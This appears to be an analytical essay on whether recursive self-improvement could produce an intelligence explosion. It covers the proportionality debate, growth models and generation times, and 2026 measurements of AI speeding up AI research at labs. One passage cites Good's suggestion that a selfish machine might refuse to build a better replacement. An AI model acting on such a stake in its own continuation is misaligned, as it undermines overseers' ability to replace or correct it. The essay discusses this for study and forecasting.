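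Kelly makes much the same point about what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow. If physicists were a thousand times smarter but had no particle collider, he writes, they would learn nothing new. He argues that inventing new kinds of minds also takes trial and error. Trial and error is less of an obstacle for software than for biology, because an experiment on an AI system runs on computers and may finish in hours. But computers are scarce, and according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), whether this prevents an intelligence explosion depends heavily on how easily extra research effort can substitute for extra computing power.

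### The proportionality assumption

The amplification premise covers the step from AI slightly above human level to AI far above it. Chalmers supports it by considering a series of machines. The first is some amount more intelligent than the people or system that created it, and each machine creates another that is more intelligent than itself by at least the same amount. If the series goes on long enough, it reaches superintelligence.

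The argument depends on each machine being able to design a more intelligent one without the percentage gain shrinking from one step to the next. Chalmers gets this from his proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this assumption, if one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

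Suppose that the first machine is 10% more intelligent than people, on some scale where percentages make sense. If the assumption holds and every machine is 10% better than the last, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If instead the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, each machine is still better than the last, but none is ever more than about 21% above the human level, so the series never reaches superintelligence.

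Chalmers notes that the assumption only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. The choice of scale matters, though, because any measure that doubles at regular intervals rises in equal steps if you take its logarithm, as both Chalmers and Walsh point out. The argument is interesting only if a large number on the chosen scale corresponds to what people would recognise as a huge difference in intelligence.

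A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered an analogy that shows how the assumption could fail. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers took the comparison seriously, but suggested that a teacher who is 10% better might not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce the gains. AI designers, unlike teachers, can change the learner's architecture and hardware, so AI has more room to improve. But an argument with the same form as Good's can lead to an absurd conclusion, so the form alone doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion would happen.

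Chalmers offered only brief positive evidence for proportionality. He suggested that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objected that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence of what happens after many rounds of improvement. He also objected that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Both criticisms seem right, and the example shows at most that small differences between designers can sometimes matter a great deal.

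### When the gains shrink

Walsh argues that AI research usually begins with easy gains and then slows, so a self-improving AI might resemble the series whose gains halve each time. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who held that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step.

Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number. But an explosion also requires the improvements to come quickly. This sum needs 12,367 terms to pass ten, which would take about 3,000 years at one generation every three months.

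Thorstad makes the fullest case that they would not. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Drug companies brought more than forty new drugs to approval in the United States for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. AI researchers might be better at making discoveries, but this would not increase the number left to make.

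He adds that a single bottleneck can limit a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole computation runs at most ten times faster. Energy, money and the laws of physics also impose limits. Thorstad calls the prediction of sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude an extraordinary claim, and says its advocates have not produced the extraordinary evidence it requires. He doesn't say that these obstacles make an explosion physically impossible.

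World population shows how wrong it can be to extrapolate a growth curve. Population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that computers' performance has grown far more slowly than their power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in ratings. But this comparison depends on the rating scale. In the standard Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above is expected to score a hundred times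 as much. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

Thorstad invites advocates to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. One candidate is the length of the AI research tasks that systems can complete. By Chan and colleagues' figures, this has grown more than a thousandfold since 2023. But that is only three years of growth, and Thorstad asks for evidence that fast growth will last. A task that takes a thousand times as long also may not require a thousand times as much intelligence.

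Advocates have replied that diminishing returns are compatible with an explosion. Ideas may become harder to find, but progress still accelerates if AI increases the amount of research faster than the difficulty rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this rising difficulty in its model and works out when AI would overcome it. The reply shows that an explosion is possible, but judging whether it is likely requires measuring the returns to research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that the returns to software research may be high enough but that the evidence is not conclusive.

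Others defend a more modest claim. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the objections to the weak version are much less compelling, yet that this version is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will surpass people by orders of magnitude. His arguments have less force against a shorter burst of improvement that leaves AI well above human ability and then slows.

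Chalmers makes a similar point about machines that never become much more intelligent than the best human scientists, but do become much faster and more numerous. He imagines a system that does in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years. People would find such a system hard to follow, even if its designers could not make it any more intelligent.

### Limits from physics and computation

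The proportionality assumption would also fail if intelligence had a ceiling not far above the human level. Kelly asks why humans couldn't be the limit. Walsh thinks people are probably not at the limit but sees little reason to assume it is far away. Chalmers argues that a ceiling this low would mean evolution had stopped near the maximum by coincidence. Head size and the body's energy supply limit the brain but not a data centre. Good considered a ceiling on machine intelligence as early as 1962 and thought there probably wasn't one.

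Computer science provides more precise limits. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. For others, every known method becomes hopelessly slow as the problem grows. Walsh argues that even exponential improvements in performance would not overcome such limits, and that approximate shortcuts have limits too. Yampolskiy accepts that these limits exist but denies that they prevent an explosion, because a superintelligence only has to outperform people, not solve every problem. He also suggests that different kinds of computers, such as quantum computers, might avoid these limits, but quantum computers cannot solve undecidable problems either.

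In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a supposed limit on algorithms that most complexity theorists had believed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each of n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Checking every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps, and under the hypothesis every method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

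The result removes an assumed obstacle but no proven ones, so undecidable problems are still undecidable. Whether P equals NP is also still open, so nobody knows whether 3-SAT has a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n³. A method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential can still be useless in practice. For example, one that takes 2 to the power √n steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables.

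The episode does count against Yampolskiy's claim, made in earlier work and repeated in his reply to Walsh, that if P and NP differ, better solutions to the hardest problems would come from more hardware and not from higher intelligence. Here a better idea brought a large theoretical improvement without new hardware. Researchers should therefore be slow to treat an unproved limit as a barrier to AI. In any case, complexity was never a strong objection to the amplification premise. Evolution produced human brains without solving 3-SAT exactly, and nobody has shown that designing a better mind requires exact solutions to such problems.

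### What is the "self" that improves?

In Chalmers's series, each machine creates the next. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Each time developers automate a step, they replace some human judgement with an automatic signal, such as a test that a program either passes or fails. The system then improves at whatever the signal measures. Salvaggio notes that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Improvement at these tasks doesn't show that AI can make the other judgements that AI research requires, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

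He compares a loop without fresh input to a microphone next to its loudspeaker, which only howls. Copies of one model tend to behave alike, so a large team of them may keep making the same choices. As evidence, he cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering well, but they chose poor hypotheses and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed.

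The argument for an explosion can hold even if no single system improves itself. On the "easy" reading in *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, AI only has to build its successors. The loop is then the whole laboratory, including its data, computers, tests and staff. But this makes Salvaggio's question more important. If people still choose the goals and judge the results, they are part of that loop, and they don't get faster with each generation. Proportionality would then have to hold for the whole laboratory, not just for the AI. The study Salvaggio cites shows what certain agents could do in mid-2026, so it cannot show that later systems will need people for the same judgements.

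### Where most of the dispute lies

Even if all three premises are true, people or machines might choose not to keep creating greater machines. Good noted in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a better replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation the most likely defeater. He allows that the process might restart if just one machine above human level strongly wanted to create greater machines. But if other machines had reached that level first, they might be able to stop that machine.

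Amplification is the most contested of the premises. Most of Walsh's and Thorstad's arguments dispute what would come after human-level AI rather than human-level AI itself. Chalmers thought the case for a full singularity might depend largely on proportionality, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on it.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society come more from different views of technological history than from technical disagreements. The argument over the burden of proof fits this pattern. Thorstad finds an intelligence explosion extraordinary because he starts from the many kinds of growth that slowed down, but someone who starts from the long acceleration of technology may not find it extraordinary. Still, researchers can partly test the assumptions that matter most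 here by measuring whether better AI speeds up AI research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and how much of that research still has to wait for people, experiments or computers.

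## When a self-improvement loop runs away and when it fades: the mathematics

In Chalmers's argument, everything depends on whether each machine's improvement keeps pace with the one before. But the argument counts machines and leaves out how long each takes to build. To study the speed of a self-improvement loop, researchers usually start from an equation for the rate of progress:

dA/dt = kA^p

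Here A is a measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If p is 0, AI improves at the same speed however good it gets. An AI that is twice as capable improves twice as fast if p is 1, and four times as fast if p is 2.

### Three loops that start alike

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. Capability then grows at the same initial rate for every value of p, but the growth rates soon differ.

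| Years | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With p = 0.5, the solution is A = (1 + t/2)², where t is time in years. A never stops growing, but its growth rate fades from 100% a year at the start to 50% after two years. With p = 1, the growth rate stays at 100% a year, compounded continuously, and A grows exponentially as e^t. With p = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)². The growth rate reaches 200% a year when A is 4 and 2,000% when A is 400, and at two years the formula divides by zero.

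Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if it exceeds every finite level before a fixed date. In this equation, growth is both whenever p is above 1. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) gives a formula for the date, which is 1/(k(p − 1)) when A starts at 1. With k = 1, the singularity arrives after two years if p is 1.5, after ten years if p is 1.1 and after a hundred years if p is 1.01. A loop can therefore be mathematically singular and still look much like exponential growth for a long time.

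In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a researcher at Oxford University, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Ord treats the infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before the date when the model predicts it. Singular growth might still be a good model of an AI's rise over many orders of magnitude before the model fails, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of many things that later level off.

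### Where the exponent comes from

To explain why p might be above or below 1, recent work mostly builds on a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

In Jones's model, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive they are.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, reflects duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why research differs from manufacturing. A company that doubles its workers, land and machines can at least double its output, but a second research team that writes the same paper as the first adds almost nothing.

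The exponent β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology's percentage growth rate is proportional to 1/A^β. If β is 0.25, technology that is 16 times better improves at half the percentage rate. A fixed number of human researchers therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology has grown exponentially because the number of researchers has grown.

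AI changes the picture because better technology can itself supply more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A stand for its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of each unit of computing power. The amount of AI labour is then the computing power C multiplied by A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (CA)^λ · A^(1 − β) = δC^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, everything in front of the last A is a constant, and the equation has the same form as the one above, with

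p = 1 + λ − β

So p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. The loop runs away if the larger workforce more than makes up for the remaining ideas being harder to find, and fades if it doesn't.

Ord points out that this strictly models a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because A measures how much work AI can do, not how clever it is. He suggests treating it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also spend their time making AI more intelligent whenever that worked better.

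Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, generalise the condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add the strengths of all the loops. Suppose that algorithms that are 1% more efficient make AI 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability speeds up work on algorithms by 0.6%. The loop through capability then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, with an elasticity of 0.8, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. In Jones's model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through AI labour is λ, so the total is p.

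This way of counting makes it easy to add other loops. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), for instance, adds a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research. In one of its simulations, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities can change as AI improves. If AI takes over most research tasks but people must still choose which experiments to run, extra capability speeds up research less and less. Shortages of chips or data could have the same effect. A loop with a total above 1 today might therefore produce only a spurt of growth.

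### How p relates to r

Researchers also use a measure called the returns to research effort, r, and it is easy to confuse with p. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) defines it through a question: when the total research effort so far doubles, how many times does software double? In Jones's model, the answer is

r = λ/β

The exponent is p = 1 + λ − β = 1 + β(r − 1). Both p and r are above 1 when λ is larger than β and below 1 when λ is smaller, so either can be used to tell whether a loop accelerates, but they are different quantities. Ord writes the exponent as r, so his r is the p used here.

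Software research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, multiplies λ by a factor α that represents the importance of labour. Its middle estimates are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. With these values, r = 0.3/0.25 = 1.2, while p is only 1 + 0.3 − 0.25 = 1.05.

With these values, including an r of 1.2, each doubling of software takes only about 3.4% less time than the one before. Software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the doubling time fell by half. We can therefore say little about how sudden an explosion would be from knowing only that r is above 1, because the speed also depends on β and on how fast progress is when AI takes over the research.

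### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is either singular or no faster than exponential. Ord shows that this is a quirk of using a fixed power of A. He replaces kA^p with an arbitrary function f(A) and calculates how long A takes to reach infinity. Each small increase in A takes a time equal to its size divided by the current speed, f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. There is a singularity if this integral is finite. Otherwise A never reaches infinity, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

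In the p = 1.5 loop, the first doubling takes about seven months. Each later doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take exactly two years in total.

Ord's main counterexample is dA/dt = A log(A). Doubling times shrink here too, but roughly in the pattern 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of those fractions grows without limit. If A starts at about 2.7, it passes 1,600 after two years and 500 million after three. The percentage growth rate rises forever, but A remains finite at all times.

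This function could describe a real research community. Suppose each of A AI researchers becomes slightly more productive as the community grows, because there are more results to build on. If that benefit is proportional to the logarithm of the community's size, total progress is proportional to A log(A). Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Real improvements do not feed back continuously. If they did, Ord thinks this function would be little more than an interesting footnote, because a slight amount of duplication or difficulty would push growth out of such a narrow range.

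### Why generation time matters

In all the equations so far, each tiny improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and often train a new model before the result can help with further research. This takes one generation time.

The p = 1.5 loop grows much more slowly with a generation time of three months, meaning that AI research runs at the speed set by the current system for three months before a better one takes over. Each quarter then adds ¼A^1.5 to A. Starting from 1, the levels after each quarter are 1.25, 1.60, 2.11, 2.87, 4.08, 6.15, 9.96 and 17.8. The last level is reached after two years, when the continuous version becomes infinite. With monthly steps, A would be about 67 by then.

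Growth in three-month steps is still explosive in the everyday sense. A reaches about 1,700 after three years and 400 billion after four. But A is never infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any date and each adds a finite amount. Likewise, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, found that their models of the growth of populations and inventions had singularities only when they treated time as continuous.

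A loop made of separate rounds can therefore be singular only if it completes infinitely many rounds before some date. Ord's theorem states exactly what that takes. There is a singularity if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in A add up to an infinite total.

Generation times that shrink towards zero don't by themselves produce a singularity. If they are 1 month, ½ month, ⅓ month and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the first is 1 month and each later one is half the one before, infinitely many generations take only two months.

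Larger gains in each round can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048 in three rounds, and the next number has more than 600 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total time grows without limit as rounds are added. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 101 months, and A grows without limit in that time, so this loop does have a singularity, although A rises by less than 10 in the first 12,000 rounds. The example is absurd as a forecast, but it shows that growth can look unimpressive for thousands of rounds and still end in a singularity.

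Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop should produce super-exponential growth without a singularity. Such growth requires only that the gains per round grow fast enough, whereas a singularity requires developers to shorten each round almost to nothing.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently reached a related result by adding a delay to a continuous model. The paper borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology, where it is the number of people each patient infects. Here it compares how much an extra gain in AI capability helps later research with how much harder that research has become. The effects of a small gain grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1, and die out if it is below 1. More researchers or computing power can speed up this growth, but only up to a point. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle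 takes three months, the effects can grow at most 1.5-fold per cycle, or about fivefold a year, however much research goes on within each cycle.

### Solomonoff's four years

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop with a shrinking delay four decades ago, and Ord retells the idea in its simplest form. Suppose computing speeds double every two years because of the work of human researchers, and AI then takes over that work. After the first two years, computers are twice as fast, so the AI researchers also work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after takes six months, then three months, and so on:

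2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The generation times add up to a finite total and the speed doubles every round, so the loop meets both of Ord's conditions. Its growth is singular, and its computing speed becomes infinite after four years.

In Solomonoff's original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the cost of computing initially halves every four years, at a pace proportional to the size of the computer science community, including AI. A steady budget therefore buys more artificial scientists each year, and once they match the human community in size, costs halve every two years. If the yearly budget could buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting prices, the equations reach infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, but thought it very likely that the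 scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. The halving series comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky, which *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes under the name "Solomonoff's law".

Several things would stop the series in practice. Ord notes that chip companies have needed ever more researchers and money to keep Moore's law going, so doubling the research speed would not halve the time to the next doubling. Factories also need time to produce a new generation of chips, especially if it requires a new method. Physics also limits how fast a computer can be. Hutter thinks these limits will probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but adds that today's computers are so far below them that the change could still be enormous.

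Suppose that researchers can't shorten the generation time below three months. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3 months. After four years, when speed would have become infinite in the original series, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. After five years they are 512 times as fast. Speed continues to grow exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year, but the growth rate no longer rises.

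Adding more AI researchers might not lower such a floor. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. AI experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at the same time, but don't make any single experiment finish sooner.

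The standard equations hold λ constant, so each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion. Trammell adds a limit on how much work researchers can usefully do in parallel, which better tools can raise. If the limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, the standard results still hold. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell still expects automation to produce an explosion, but argues that hardly anyone has studied how fast this limit rises.

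### Ord's phases of an explosion

Solomonoff's loop with a three-month floor resembles the course that Ord considers plausible for a real intelligence explosion. Before AI contributes much, human research produces exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall from human towards machine timescales, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential. When generation times can't fall any further, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, AI capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling, making the whole curve S-shaped.

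This course depends on each round improving AI by a constant percentage. If each round added only a constant amount, growth would be linear instead of exponential once generation times stopped falling.

Ord doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero, because self-improvement loops run at very different speeds. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. An agent could redesign its scaffold millions of times, but the scaffold is only a small part of the system, and the possible improvements to it would probably soon run out.

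The ceiling could be in any of several places:

- Intelligence itself has limits. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- A given amount of matter and energy can support only so much intelligence. Our solar system has one star, and reaching others would take a long time.
- Silicon chips may have a limit far below what physics allows.
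- Neural networks may have a limit far below what the best possible algorithms could achieve on the same hardware.
- Training data may lack information that AI needs for some skills, especially knowledge that people never write down.
- The first systems in the loop may have weaknesses that stop progress before any of these limits matters.

Ord's list gives reasons to expect an intelligence explosion to stop before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, and it suggests that two explosions might stop at different levels. People often assume that an explosion would end only at those limits and so produce a nearly omniscient system. An earlier stop would not necessarily let people catch up, because the system might already be far above human ability.

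Progress would probably start to slow well before it reached a ceiling. In Forethought's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. Forethought chose this steady decline for simplicity and says it could be too steep or too gentle. In Burtsev's model, a period of self-amplification can also end when research becomes too hard, although a new scientific approach could move the limit and start another period.

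### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Researchers cannot compare these equations with real AI until they choose what A measures, and that choice affects the shape of the curve. Chalmers and Walsh noted that exponential progress on one scale is linear progress on its logarithm. In the growth equation, replacing A with its logarithm changes p from 1 to 0, although nothing about the AI has changed.

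Elo ratings are logarithmic in this way, which is why Ord, too, rejects the claim that chess programs have improved only linearly. The same progress can be called linear or exponential, and neither description is more correct without a reason to prefer one scale. Forethought has a reason for its scale, because it counts software as twice as good when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI. But when an AI gets smarter instead of needing less computing power, Forethought has to make speculative assumptions to convert that improvement into an equivalent number of copies.

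Whether growth is singular depends much less on the choice of scale. If A goes to infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, because a logarithm has no upper limit. In the p = 1.5 loop, both go to infinity after two years. Whether growth is super-exponential does depend on the scale, since A can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm does not.

Even a real singularity in a measure of AI performance might be harmless. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. If an AI's error rate falls to zero on a certain date, its mean time between failures becomes infinite on that date, but the share of tasks it gets right only reaches 100%. Ord compares this to early descriptions of black holes, which had a singularity at the event horizon that later turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

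He thinks the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation organisation METR, has a similar weakness. It is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean the AI never failed at the kinds of computer task in the test. Such an AI might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Even unlimited efficiency might not help with tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically, so a singularity in efficiency could leave AI below human level at some kinds of work.

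### What measurements can't settle

Researchers cannot determine whether growth will be singular by measuring p or r today, because the answer depends on every level of A up to infinity and they can observe only a short stretch. For example, two loops could both follow p = 1.5 until A reaches 100, after which p drops to 0.8 in only one of them. No measurement made before that point could distinguish them. Ord therefore considers measured values above 1 to be limited evidence for an explosion, and values below 1 to be limited evidence against it. He recommends also looking at how the measured value is changing, and at how quickly and how far generation times can fall.

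When p is close to 1, it is also hard to tell early on whether a loop will run away or fade. With A and k starting at 1, a loop with p = 0.95 reaches 2.65 after a year and one with p = 1.05 reaches 2.79. The first will eventually fade and the second has a singularity after 20 years, but after one year they differ by only about 5%. Measures of AI capability are too rough to detect that difference reliably.

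Rising growth rates don't prove that a singularity is coming either. If a measure of capability, A, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would be about 310 times its starting level after a year but would never become infinite. A forecaster using the equation dA/dt = kA^p might still predict a singularity from the first three months. Fast growth at any one time is even weaker evidence. Burtsev points out that heavy spending on researchers and chips can produce rapid progress without any self-amplification, while a self-amplifying loop can start so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress.

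Attempts to date a singularity from past data have a poor record. In the 1960 model of world population, the population becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, but actual population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s. Bellina and colleagues found that such dates depend heavily on where the data end. They write that the same method would have led Charlemagne to expect a singularity in about 300 years and Napoleon to expect one in about 30.

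Because generation time matters so much, Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report theirs, especially for the main stages of training. He told Wiblin (2026) in an interview that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't see the obstacles to a singularity as a reason to relax. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, there would be no singularity and no further acceleration, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety researchers, company boards and lawmakers who now have three years to respond to a new capability would have less than four months.

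## How far AI already improves AI, and whether the loop is strong enough

Applying the equations for a self-improvement loop requires measuring how much AI speeds up AI research today, and whether that help would grow faster than the difficulty of research once AI did all of it. Between June and November 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published several measurements of AI's current contribution. The results range from an eightfold increase to no significant change, largely because they measure different things.

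### Anthropic's acceleration

Anthropic reported that AI was writing over 80% of its code by May 2026. It also reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality.

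METR, the evaluation organisation behind the time-horizon measure, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 investigating Anthropic from the inside to measure its progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, test scores for released and unreleased models, and data on staffing and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic has recently improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

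The main published evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

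METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way.

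Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a true figure above two considered plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

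The estimated acceleration also depends on the choice of trend line. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and finds that it also fits a one-off jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a jump with no acceleration afterwards could explain the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Both readings include some acceleration, but they differ in how much of the past year's gain they attribute to a single increase in model size, which Anthropic can't repeat every year without much more computing power.

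### Google DeepMind's steady index

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of the lab's production code. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

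Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. He used the term in its loosest sense, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

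Both statements can be true. If research gets harder every year, a lab needs more and more help just to keep its pace. AI could then be a major cause of the lab's gains even if they come no faster than before.

### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Tests of specific research skills avoid some of these problems because outsiders choose the tasks and can compare AI directly with people. The results depend heavily on which part of research the test covers.

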